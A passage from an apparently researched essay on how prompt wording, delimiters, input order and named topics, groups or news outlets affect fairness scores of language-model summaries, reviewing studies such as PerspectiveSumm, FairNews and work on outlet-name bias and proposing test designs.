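Published fairness rankings conflict, possibly because of the prompts used. On tweets sorted by political ideology, Li and colleagues found GPT-3.5 slightly fairer than GPT-4, and they note that earlier work had found the opposite. The choice of score may also matter. Within PerspectiveSumm, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on BUR for election tweets (79.93 against 81.38) but worse on UER (6.99 against 6.48). The two teams also used different tweets, versions of GPT-4 and instructions about length. Neither paper rules out an effect of the request.

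### The closest thing to a paraphrase test

None of these papers appears to include the obvious experiment of rewording the basic request, keeping its meaning, and measuring fairness again. Instead, they vary the instructions added to it. Zhang and colleagues added instructions about length and group shares, and Li and colleagues added a request for fairness. In REFER, Huang and colleagues added several kinds of instruction, and they acknowledge that they wrote their prompts by hand without extensive optimisation.

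One REFER prompt is fairly close to a paraphrase of the basic request. It puts "Let's think step by step" in front of that request. It is still an instruction variant because it asks the model to work differently, but it doesn't mention fairness, groups or length, so a robust fairness score shouldn't change much. The table gives BUR for product reviews, averaged over balanced and skewed inputs.

| Model | Basic request | With the extra sentence | Change |
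|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.59 | 57.44 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.67 | 55.15 | +0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 55.37 | 54.89 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.19 | 56.15 | −1.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 58.22 | 58.15 | −0.07 |

The largest change is about nine summaries in 900. The order of the models is almost the same, except that GPT-4o replaces GPT-4o-mini in first place. Those two are less than a point apart under both prompts, so neither result is a good reason to call one fairer.

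Llama-3-8B's results are less reassuring on SPD, the score that classifies each statement. With the extra sentence, the model looked fairer on reviews, where its average gap fell from 27.97 to 25.53, but less fair on political tweets, where the gap rose from 34.63 to 37.17. The drop on reviews moved it ahead of Llama-3-70B. Both changes were about 2.5 points, while the gaps for Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed by at most 0.73 points on either kind of text.

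Llama-3-8B may be more sensitive to wording, as smaller models often seem to be. The length limit may also have played a part. Huang and colleagues capped every output at 256 tokens, and about a quarter of Llama-3-8B's summaries were longer than roughly 205 words, which is close to the most that 256 tokens can hold. The limit probably cut some of them off mid-sentence. Review summaries often put praise before complaints, as both sample summaries in the REFER paper do, so a cut-off would tend to remove complaints. Any wording that led the model to write more would then make its summaries look more positive, even if the uncut versions would have covered both sides.

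The BUR results suggest that a neutral addition has little effect on larger instruction-following models. But they cover only one addition to one request, and the paper doesn't appear to report how much the scores vary by chance. The political tweets add little evidence on BUR because that score hardly changed under any of the base prompts.

### Rewording other bias tests

Researchers have done proper paraphrase tests on other measures of bias. In the stereotype test by Gan and colleagues, equivalent wordings moved each model's score by 5 to 14 points.

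If summary fairness scores moved that much, and by different amounts for different models, the five leading models on Amazon reviews could rank in almost any order. But the scales are different, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger effects in summaries.

A stereotype question usually has a short answer, such as agree or disagree, and a small change in wording can reverse it if the model is close to undecided. A summary contains several points, and the same change may affect only one of them. The request is also a small part of a summarisation prompt. The PerspectiveSumm template for Amazon reviews has fewer than 30 words of fixed text, while the reviews themselves average about 350. Rewording the request also leaves the reviews unchanged, whereas rewording a stereotype question can change what the model is judging.

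On the other hand, writing a summary involves many more choices, including how long it should be, which complaints to merge and what to put first, and the request can influence all of them. A small change in each summary can also cause a large change in BUR. If most summaries are just above the threshold for fairness, a wording that lowers each score slightly could make most of them unfair.

I would guess that neutral rewordings matter little for large instruction-following models and more for small or base models, but there is too little evidence from summaries to be confident. As in the other bias tests, the effect needs to be measured against a noise floor.

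Some edits to the PerspectiveSumm request would make better tests than others. Deleting "i.e. a summary" should not change the request's meaning, because the closing cue already mentions a summary. Replacing "salient information" with "main points" is more likely to change it, since a model could take the main points to be whatever most reviewers said. Deleting "short" would probably lengthen the summaries, and a change in fairness might then come from the length.

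## Separating and ordering the inputs

A prompt for multi-document summarisation has to show where each input text ends and put the texts in some order. Both choices can change how the model processes the material, even though they aren't part of the request itself.

### Marking the boundaries

The PerspectiveSumm templates separate the texts with "||" and explain this separator. A template could instead use line breaks, numbered labels or a pair of tags around each text. With a chat model, each text can also go in a separate message. Some templates don't explain how to tell the texts apart. For example, the baseline prompt that Huang and colleagues used for news summaries just mentions "the following documents."

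Models built for multi-document summarization have less need for an explanation of the separator. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez et al., 2023) describes the usual method, in which special tokens separate the documents and the model learns to use them in training. A general-purpose model has to infer what "||" means from the prompt and from any uses of the symbol in its training data.

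Here are four invented kettle reviews in three layouts. The first uses a symbol and explains it:

```
The reviews below have "||" between them.
Boils fast. Very quiet. || Boils fast but the lid sticks. || The lid sticks. || Leaked after a week. Returned it.
```

The second uses numbered labels:

```
Review 1: Boils fast. Very quiet.
Review 2: Boils fast but the lid sticks.
Review 3: The lid sticks.
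Review 4: Leaked after a week. Returned it.
```

The third has no marker:

```
Boils fast. Very quiet. Boils fast but the lid sticks. The lid sticks. Leaked after a week. Returned it.
```

In the first two layouts, three of the four buyers complain, two of them about the lid. In the third, the six sentences could come from anywhere between one and six buyers. A model could easily read "The lid sticks" as the second buyer repeating the complaint. It might then write that one buyer had trouble with the lid, or merge the praise and the complaints into one mixed opinion.

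A poor choice of marker could also give long texts too much weight. If line breaks separate the reviews, a complaint in five paragraphs looks like five complaints. Numbered labels might have the opposite effect, because they give a one-line review the same weight as a long one. A summary that gave every reviewer equal space could then count as unfair to the group that wrote more, because the PerspectiveSumm scores measure the input by word count.

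All of this is conjecture, because no published study appears to have changed only the delimiter and measured the fairness of the resulting summaries. The evidence has to come from other tasks.

### One character between worked examples

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formatting could change performance by up to 76 points on a set of language tasks. That figure comes from the literature review in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), in which Su, Zhang and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of delimiters so far.

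They tested question answering. Each prompt contained several example questions with their answers, followed by a new question for the model to answer. The team changed only the character between the examples, trying the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They tested small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They also ran GPT-4o on one of these, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU.

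| Model | Best character | Worst character | Vertical bar | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 40.2 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 41.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 42.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 75.9 | 67.1 |

The larger Llama was not reliably more robust than the smaller one. On commonsense questions, its accuracy varied by 40 points, and the 8B model's varied by 29. But on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, no model's accuracy varied by more than 10.5 points and Qwen's varied by only 1.8, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

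GPT-4o's drop of more than 45 points calls for some caution. Su and colleagues had to extract its answers from generated text, and they wrote a new extraction rule after the standard one failed. Some of the apparent errors after a question mark may be answers that the new rule missed. If we exclude the results for the question mark and the colon, GPT-4o's scores range from 61 to 79.

Su and colleagues' full MMLU results show that the choice of delimiter can change which model leads, a weaker claim than their conclusion that it can put any model in the lead. When the three small models all get the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama never leads, so it could come first only if the other two got a different character. The choice still matters for anyone who relies on a shared template, since replacing "!" with a line break takes Qwen from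 almost five points ahead of Gemma to 1.6 points behind.

### Possible explanations

Su and colleagues suggest that a good delimiter steers the model towards the relevant part of the prompt. They tested this on a dictionary task, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to find a key in the prompt and return its value. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then removed parts of the prompt to estimate how much each key influenced the output. The correct key's estimated influence was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. This supports their explanation, but only for one model, one simple task and two delimiters.

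The characters' meaning may also matter. In the team's settings, the separator is the only thing between the answer to one example and the next question, so an answer can appear as "B?", which looks doubtful, or "B!", which looks confident. Across the 13 combinations of model and benchmark, the exclamation mark gave the best score in six and the question mark gave the worst in six. Su and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and it may be wrong. If it is right, part of the effect doesn't come from marking boundaries and wouldn't carry over to a "||" between reviews.

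Another possibility is that some symbols split the text into more tokens. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models looked up values in a list of long identifiers when the symbol inside the identifiers changed. Replacing hyphens with ampersands cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 81% to 10%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, symbols that produced more tokens tended to give lower accuracy (correlation −0.82). But Llama-2's accuracy varied with the symbol even though the token count stayed the same, so token counts can't be the whole explanation.

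For some tasks, any delimiter may work. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the internal states of four models reveal that two words rhyme. A slash, a comma and a dot between the words worked about equally well, and all three worked better than no delimiter. Detecting rhymes is very different from summarising, but the result suggests that a test of delimiters should include a version without one.

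These findings apply only loosely to summaries. A multiple-choice score depends on a single letter, and the worked examples only guide the answer. In a summarization task, the separated texts are what the model summarizes, so misreading a boundary could directly change the summary's content. But a model that misreads one boundary among eight reviews still reads most of the material correctly.

### Explaining the delimiter

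Naming the delimiter at the start of the prompt was the most promising remedy that Su and colleagues tried. Average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks for the three models they tested this way. Qwen gained 14 points on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 28 on the commonsense questions.

However, the remedy did not reliably make scores more consistent. On the commonsense questions, the gap between the best and worst delimiters shrank from 40 to 18 points for the larger Llama but grew from 29 to 46 for the smaller one. Consistency matters more than a high average when comparing fairness scores. The PerspectiveSumm template sensibly explains "||" to the model, but the choice of symbol may still affect the scores.

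Su and colleagues also recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as defaults, but GPT-4o scored below its own average with both. Line breaks are also a problem for reviews because they can occur inside a text.

They also tried to train the sensitivity away by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on data with randomly varied delimiters, but saw no consistent improvement. This result is harder to interpret because there was little sensitivity left to remove. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the model's MMLU scores already stayed between 57.0 and 58.1 across all 30 characters. That narrow range also shows that large effects are not inevitable, even in a small model.

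### The FairNews test of order

Huang and colleagues tested whether the order of the articles in a prompt affects the fairness of the summary. They used FairNews, their dataset of 181 news events, each with articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Thirteen models summarised every event under four orderings: a random order, and orders that began with a left-leaning, a centrist or a right-leaning article.

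The team compared each of the three chosen openings with the random order on five scores: neutral tone, balance between the three leanings, agreement with the input proportions, coverage of named entities such as people and organisations, and sentiment towards those entities. None of the 195 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The mean effect size was 0.061, so the averages typically differed by about 6% of a standard deviation.

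This is good evidence against a large, general effect of order on these scores, but it doesn't prove that order has no effect. A non-significant result may still be compatible with a modest difference. With 181 events in each condition, an ordinary test that treats the conditions as separate samples reaches significance only when the observed effect is at least about 0.21. If one comparison gives an effect of 0.06, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.27. To demonstrate equality, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that every value in the plausible range is smaller than that in either direction.

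The tests also seem to have been too conservative. If order made no difference, we would expect about ten of the 195 tests to be significant by chance, and an average p-value of about 0.5. None was significant, and the average was 0.606. The comparisons overlap, so the number of chance results could vary a lot. But we would also expect this pattern if the tests treated the four sets of summaries as unrelated, even though they describe the same events. Comparing summaries of the same event would make a small effect easier to detect.

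The averages show a faint sign of such an effect. For 10 of the 13 models, the gap between the most and least represented leanings was wider when a left-leaning article came first than when the order was random. The mean gap rose from 0.559 to 0.570. This could be chance, since each ordering seems to have been run only once, with words sampled randomly.

Huang and colleagues also report an analysis of variance, but its results for position look like a calculation error, so the pairwise tests are the better evidence. The analysis gives F = 0.00 and p = 1.000 for position on every score. F compares the differences between group averages with the remaining variation, so a value of zero requires practically identical averages. The averages they report differ, and in the same analysis they find a significant interaction between model size and position for neutral tone.

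A larger problem is that the scores don't reflect which side benefits. Suppose a summary has ten sentences. When the right-leaning article comes first, six sentences lean right, three lean left and one is centrist. When the left-leaning article comes first, the left and right counts swap. Changing the order has reversed the slant, but the gap between the largest and smallest shares is 0.5 both times. If the inputs are balanced, the score for agreement with the input proportions is also the same for both summaries.

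The random order was also a weak baseline, because it already puts a left-leaning article first in about a third of three-article events. Comparing left-first with right-first summaries, using a score that shows direction, would have been a stronger test.

### Studies that found an effect of order

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, used a measure that shows which text benefits from the input order. Ma assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set with the articles in all six possible orders, and Ma compared every summary with each of its three sources.

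Summaries resembled an article more, as measured by BERTScore, when it came first than when it came second or third. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.04 and was significant for all three kinds of article, while second and third place did not differ. The first article had this advantage even though the prompt asked for an overview that "fairly represents all sides". Two other measures, one of shared word sequences and one of factual consistency, showed no significant effect, so the evidence for an advantage depends on one measure and one model.

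Ma's result and the FairNews result can both be right. If summaries slightly favour the first article regardless of its politics, changing the order changes which side they lean towards, but a score that ignores the direction of the lean may hardly change.

Order can have a much larger effect when it keeps each group's inputs together. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) used 25 sets of 90 tweets, 30 from each of three dialect groups, and compared shuffling the tweets with sorting them by dialect. Their fairness gap is the difference between the summary's highest and lowest similarity to a group's tweets, so zero means equal representation.

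| Order of tweets | Average of seven models | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English first | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| African-American English first | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hispanic-aligned English first | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Much of the average comes from older models such as BART, whose gap rose from 0.01 with shuffled tweets to 0.23 with White-aligned tweets first. BART can read only about 1,000 tokens, so it may have missed the last tweets. This limit can't explain the whole effect, because PRIMERA, which accepts longer inputs, had a gap of 0.21 in the same condition. Order had almost no effect on Claude 3 Opus.

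The order of the tweets can hide a bias, as it did with GPT-3.5. With shuffled tweets, its summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones. When the African-American tweets came first, its summaries were equally close to those two groups, and the gap was smaller than with shuffling. A researcher who had used only that order would have concluded that GPT-3.5 was fairer than Claude.

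Checks of summary quality would probably miss this kind of effect. Olabisi and Agrawal found little difference in quality between sorted and shuffled inputs. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) reports that order affected summary quality on only one dataset. DeYoung and colleagues looked instead at sentiment in film reviews and at the reported effects of treatments in medical reviews. They concluded that even the best models responded too much to the order of the inputs and too little to their content, such as the ratio of positive to negative reviews.

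Position may also matter within a text. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study of changed framing, found that summaries of single reviews and interviews were most similar to the opening third of the source. The study did not rearrange the sources, so this similarity may arise because writers put their main points first.

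Shuffling is a reasonable default, but it doesn't remove the effect of order from each summary. It mixes the groups well in a set of 90 tweets, whereas in a set of four articles one side still comes first. Over many sets, the advantage of coming first should cancel out in a signed average such as SPD, but not in BUR.

### A minimal test of delimiters

To test the delimiter alone, a researcher could take several hundred sets of reviews, shuffle each set once and keep that order throughout. The same model would then summarise each set four times under the same request, with the reviews separated by "||", line breaks, numbered labels or no marker. Work on other tasks isolates layout changes in this way. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a classification prompt that replaces the colon after each field name with a space or a tab and keeps the line breaks.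 A separate test changes the line breaks and keeps the colon. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares accuracy across whole prompt wrappers (the fixed text and formatting around a question).

The sentence that explains the delimiter needs to be tested separately from the delimiter itself. If a researcher replaces "||" with line breaks and also deletes the explanation, either change could have caused a difference in the score. Running each marker with and without an explanation would separate the two effects. Each version also needs a repeat run to measure how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same.

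Researchers can test the conjectures about blurred boundaries by including sets in which the complaints are much longer than the praise, and reviews that contain several paragraphs. If long reviews dominate when line breaks separate the inputs but not when numbered labels do, the summaries of those sets should be more negative with line breaks. Comparing phrases such as "one buyer" or "most buyers" with the actual numbers would show whether the model had misstated how many people held each opinion.

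The number of sets determines how small an effect a null result can rule out. Suppose that changing the delimiter alters the BUR verdict for 10% of the sets, with about as many becoming fair as unfair. With 100 sets, the margin of error on the difference in BUR would be about six percentage points. A null result would then rule out effects as large as those Su and colleagues found on MMLU, but not the smaller effects that could change a ranking like the one on PerspectiveSumm's Amazon reviews, where 2.5 points separate the five leading models. Even with 900 sets, the margin would be about two points.

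## Naming the topic, the groups and the sources

Most summarisation prompts include some detail about the text to be summarised. The PerspectiveSumm template for election tweets names a topic ("US Presidential Election") and a kind of text ("reviews"). A prompt can also name the groups whose opinions appear in the text, or the text's author or outlet. The two requests in each row below differ by one phrase.

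| What the phrase names | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Summarise these tweets about gun control. | Summarise these tweets about gun rights. |
| Kind of text | Summarise these reviews about the election. | Summarise these tweets about the election. |
| Groups | Summarise these reviews. | Summarise these positive and negative reviews. |
| Source | Summarise this article from the BBC. | Summarise this article from Breitbart. |

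Only the second row comes close to a paraphrase. "Gun control" and "gun rights" name opposing policies as much as they name one debate, and naming the groups or the source gives the model information it may not have had. If the fairness score changes, the model may just have used that information.

### How a name can affect a summary

A topic name helps a model decide what is relevant. Take four invented tweets of about the same length:

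- Require background checks for every sale.
- Ban assault rifles.
- The Second Amendment is not negotiable.
- I carry a gun because the police take 20 minutes.

If the topic is "gun control", the last tweet looks like a side issue because it doesn't mention a law. If a model drops it and covers the other three equally, the right-leaning share falls from 50% to 33%. That is below the 40% that BUR requires, so the summary counts as unfair. If the topic is "gun rights", the tweet about the police is central, and the model might drop the one about background checks instead. BUR would be the same for both summaries, even though they lean in opposite directions.

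Names also carry associations from the training data. Supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws tend to use different terms, so "gun rights" probably appears more often in that data near arguments for owning guns. Using the term in the prompt could make those arguments slightly more likely to appear in the summary.

A group name instead shows the model which division of the material matters. Kettle buyers, for example, differ in how satisfied they are, what they paid and how often they use the kettle. A prompt that mentions "positive and negative reviews" encourages the model to organise the summary around praise and complaints.

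### Loaded topic names

No published study appears to have changed only the topic name in a summarisation prompt and measured each group's share of the summary. The closest test, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), used question answering, with pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms. One version of a question about British military aid refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Ten models answered questions on ten topics, both by multiple choice and in free text of up to 50 words.

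On average, the two versions produced answers 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale, and the answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used. The difference was 1.01 points for gun control and 0.28 for immigration. Chance is unlikely to explain the shift, since it went in the expected direction for every model in both answer formats. The table shows how often changing the terms reversed which side a model supported.

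| Models | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna produced nearly all the multiple-choice reversals. It switched sides in 20.9% of cases, while neither Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nor Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in more than 0.9%. A loaded topic name could therefore distort a comparison between models even if every model received the same name.

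The effect on summaries is probably smaller, because the source texts limit what the model can write. The lower rate in open text fits this idea, though that rate depends on which model grades the answers and ranged from 7.8 to 20.5% for the open-weight models. The terms in these pairs also make claims about the topic they name. "Unprovoked" implies who was at fault, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms aren't strictly equivalent.

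Names that state an opinion outright have a strong effect on writing tasks. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, asked eight models to write essays, stories and other texts about 212 issues, each with a neutral, a positive and a negative name, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when given the positive name and mostly negative texts on 197 when given the negative one. A name like "gun rights" is a much weaker cue, so these figures are better read as an upper limit on its effect. Even with neutral names, GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently one way on 111 issues.

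There is some evidence that summaries are harder to slant. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of news articles, and found a pervasive drift towards the centre. If openly asking for a slant has a limited effect, naming a topic should have even less. But one model scored all the summaries, and the models in the study also tended to rate the articles as centrist, so the scorer may have missed some of the slant.

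### Calling tweets "reviews"

A review normally judges a product or service, so the word "review" in a prompt may lead a model to write a verdict. A verdict suits product reviews, but it could hide the political division that a test of election tweets is meant to measure. If one tweet calls the Republican candidate a liar and another says the same of the Democrat, both are negative as reviews of the election, and a model might write that "reviewers were unhappy with the candidates". That sentence represents neither side, but a classifier that labels text as left or right would still count it for one of them.

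Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture. The FairNews baseline prompt uses "documents" instead, but its request and material also differ, so a comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of that word.

The test would be easy to run, but the researcher would have to change every occurrence of the name. Missing the one in the closing cue, for example, would leave the model with two names for the same texts.

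### Naming the groups

A template can mention the groups in general, as in "these positive and negative reviews", or label every text, as in "Positive review: boils fast". Labeling every text lets the model count the texts in each group, which makes it easier to match the input proportions in the summary.

Naming the groups in a prompt gives the model no information about their proportions. If six reviews are positive and two are negative, a prompt that mentions "positive and negative reviews" might lead the model to give each side one paragraph, which suits equal fairness but not ratio fairness. Testing the effect of group names therefore requires inputs with groups of unequal size.

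There seems to be no test that isolates this effect either. Some prompts name the groups or, like one Huang and colleagues used on FairNews, list the publishers' leanings. These prompts also ask for balanced or proportional coverage, so an improvement could come from this information or from the request.

Naming the groups in the prompt also makes a test less realistic. A researcher knows which reviews are positive because the dataset includes ratings, but someone who pastes in a page of comments may not know what the main disagreement is.

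### Outlet names on the same article

The most detailed study of source names is Park and Kim (2025), *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*. They attributed the same news article to nine outlets in turn:

- left-leaning: Associated Press, The Guardian and HuffPost;
- centrist: BBC News, Forbes and CNBC;
- right-leaning: Fox News Digital, Daily Mail and Breitbart News.

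The models first labelled each article as left, centre or right, which the study codes as −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting the label a model gave without an outlet name from the label it gave with one shows how far the name moved its judgement. Park and Kim summarise these shifts in two numbers. Absolute sensitivity (AS) is the average size of the shift, scaled from 0 to 1. Agreement coherence (AC) measures how often the shifts go in the expected direction: left for left-leaning outlets, right for right-leaning ones, and at most 0.3 either way for centrist ones. The combined score, source-induced prediction shift (SIPS), is

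SIPS = √((AS² + AC²)/2)

A model that ignores the names still meets the condition for centrist outlets, so its AC is 1/3 and its SIPS is 0.24, not zero. On 4,500 articles, the six main models' scores ranged from 0.39 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.53 for Qwen-2.5-72B. GPT-4.1's labels moved less than the other models' labels, but usually in the expected direction.

Invented outlet names such as "Progressive Voice" and "Patriot's Chronicle" also moved most models' labels in the direction the words suggest. An outlet's name can therefore affect the labels even when the model has no information about the outlet.

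The results for summaries are much weaker. Five models summarised a smaller set of articles with and without an outlet name in the prompt, and a classifier judged the sentiment towards each person or organisation in the summary. The change was largest for Mistral-Small-24B. In its five-sentence summaries, naming an outlet changed the share of positive mentions by an average of 8.5 percentage points, the negative share by 15.9 and the neutral share by 18.2. For the other four models, the negative share changed by 12 to 14 points.

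These large averages seem to ignore the direction of each change, so random variation adds to them instead of cancelling out. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which makes their output somewhat random, and the paper reports no repeat run without an outlet name, so we don't know how much the sentiment would have changed anyway. The outlet's politics made almost no difference. Mistral's negative share changed by 15.9 points with left-leaning names, 15.8 with right-leaning names and 15.9 with centrist names. We would expect this if most of the change were noise, or if any outlet name had the same effect.

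A second classifier scored the political leaning of whole summaries from 0 (left) to 2 (right).

| Model | Left-leaning outlet | Centrist outlet | Right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Only Gemma's scores rise steadily from left to right. For the other four models, summaries with centrist names scored furthest left, which is hard to explain by the outlets' politics. All 15 averages, before rounding, are consistent with groups of 90 summaries. If the groups were that size, Gemma's gap between left and right amounts to only six summaries moving by one category.

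Individual summaries did sometimes differ in suggestive ways. For an article about a speech by Barack Obama, Gemma wrote that he "cast Trump as a threat" when the named outlet was HuffPost, but left this out when it was Breitbart. Five people also judged summaries of ten articles, and four of them saw the political stance change between outlet names more often than not. They had no pair of summaries from the same prompt for comparison, so these changes could again be ordinary variation.

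Naming a source in the prompt can also lead a model to add text that doesn't come from the article. Llama-3.3-70B ended one summary with a note that the article didn't seem to come from Breitbart because its tone was liberal. A fairness scorer that classifies each sentence would probably count the note as an opinion.

### An automatic correction

Park and Kim tried to remove the effect on the political labels by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the labelling prompt. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 received the scores on ten centrist articles and wrote a new version, until SIPS fell below 0.3 or ten rounds had passed. For Qwen, this took seven rounds, and the prompt grew from 550 to 2,969 characters. The final version contains instructions to ignore outside knowledge, tag partisan words, give each a weighted score and add up the scores.

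For five of the six models, AS fell by 42 to 69%. Qwen's fell by only 12%, from 0.439 to 0.385, although its SIPS improved from 0.529 to 0.279. Almost all of that improvement came from AC, which dropped to 0.088. Qwen's labels still moved nearly as far as before, although Park and Kim conclude that it had become insensitive to outlet names. Its AS had been just 0.100 on the ten articles used for tuning, so much of the gain seems not to have carried over to the full dataset.

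The correction applies only to labelling. Its final prompt asks for a single letter, and the study doesn't test whether a similar approach would make summaries less sensitive to outlet names.

### Naming the author

Names and labels seem to affect a model's judgements more than its summaries. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) varied the person's age, gender and cultural background in otherwise identical requests, such as loan or visa applications. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more likely to approve some groups than others. But when the models first summarised the requests, then decided from those summaries with the personal details masked, the only significant difference between groups was by age, for GPT-3.5 in English. The sentiment of the summaries also hardly differed between groups.

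*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports a similar contrast for proposed answers to questions. Models rated an answer slightly higher when the prompt said they had written it than when it credited another assistant. They corrected every wrong answer in that comparison, whichever label it had, so the comparison could not show whether the label affects correction.

An author's identity can still affect what a summary emphasises. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews about people's lives and list each person's core values. They then added one sentence to the prompt stating that the interviewee was a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. This is close to an ideal template test because only that sentence changed and each model ran five times per version.

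With the extra sentence, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or growth as a value for Black men. Llama-3.1-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Some of these results could be due to chance. Testing 20 values for four groups in three models gives 240 comparisons, and about 12 would pass a 5% test in each direction even if the sentence had no effect. The pattern for Black men is less likely to be chance because it appeared in every model. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the differences in their study were small.

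These were summaries of one person's story. In a set of 30 tweets, labels on the authors could also change whose tweets the model includes, which this experiment couldn't measure.

### Changing names in the articles

An older study shows how much a name alone can affect a summary, though it changed the input articles and not the prompt template. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) used about 158,000 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 86,000 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. Zhou and Tan replaced each politician's name with the other's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and compared the summaries before and after. The four summarisers, including BART and PEGASUS, were specialised models that predated the spread of instruction-following chatbots and needed no written request.

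The three abstractive models mentioned Trump less often than they mentioned the other presidents in the same articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" with his name. Most models linked Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This is probably because the news articles used to train the abstractive models for summarisation dated from 2007 to 2015.

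Many of these differences have p-values below 10⁻²⁰, but with so many articles, even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. For the Trump articles, an average change of about 2% of a standard deviation would be enough. Zhou and Tan avoid calling the summaries anti-Trump, and they leave open whether an ideal summary should stay the same when the name changes.

That question is easier to answer for a topic slot. A different summary may be justified when the name changes throughout an article, because the story changes too. It is much harder to justify giving one side less space when only the template changes, from "tweets about gun control" to "tweets about gun rights", and the tweets stay the same. The associations that led the older models to call Biden "Vice President" could also affect summaries through the template. The effect would probably be weaker, because a topic slot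 mentions the name only once or twice, and in Zhou and Tan's experiment the summaries changed most when the article focused on the politician.

### Choosing a name for a test

A neutral topic name can be hard to find. A labelling guide in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) treats "abortion" as neutral and "abortion rights" as left-leaning. For guns, it lists "gun control" as left-leaning and "gun rights" as right-leaning. "Gun laws" avoids both, but could still make the tweet about slow police look irrelevant. "Guns" is broader and might bring in hunting.

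The topic's name can also include both sides' terms. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) does this in a survey question with a choice between "stricter gun control measures" and "broad Second Amendment rights". In a summarisation prompt, naming the topic this way would also identify the two groups, which might encourage the model to give them equal space.

Leaving the topic out of the prompt avoids the problem when all the texts are clearly about the same thing, as with news reports of one event. It works less well when the texts include unrelated material, as some of Li and colleagues' inputs did.

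Using the names that real users type gives the most realistic results, but these names are harder to collect than they seem. Röttger and colleagues started from 1.77 million real prompts and kept users' spelling mistakes in their templates. But they wrote the neutral, positive and negative issue names themselves and removed slanted phrases from the templates. A tester who wants users' own names for a topic would have to go back to the original conversations.

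Averaging over those names could also hide unfairness. If people who favour gun ownership ask about "gun rights" and get summaries that lean right, while their opponents ask about "gun control" and get summaries that lean left, the average looks balanced even though both groups get slanted summaries. Researchers should therefore report results for each name separately, using a score that shows direction, such as SPD.

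A broad, neutral topic name is the safest default for ranking models. Repeating the test on the same tweets with each of the two partisan names provides a check. If the ranking changes between "gun control" and "gun rights", the neutral result alone is not enough to call one model fairer.

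## Asking for balance, a role or a length

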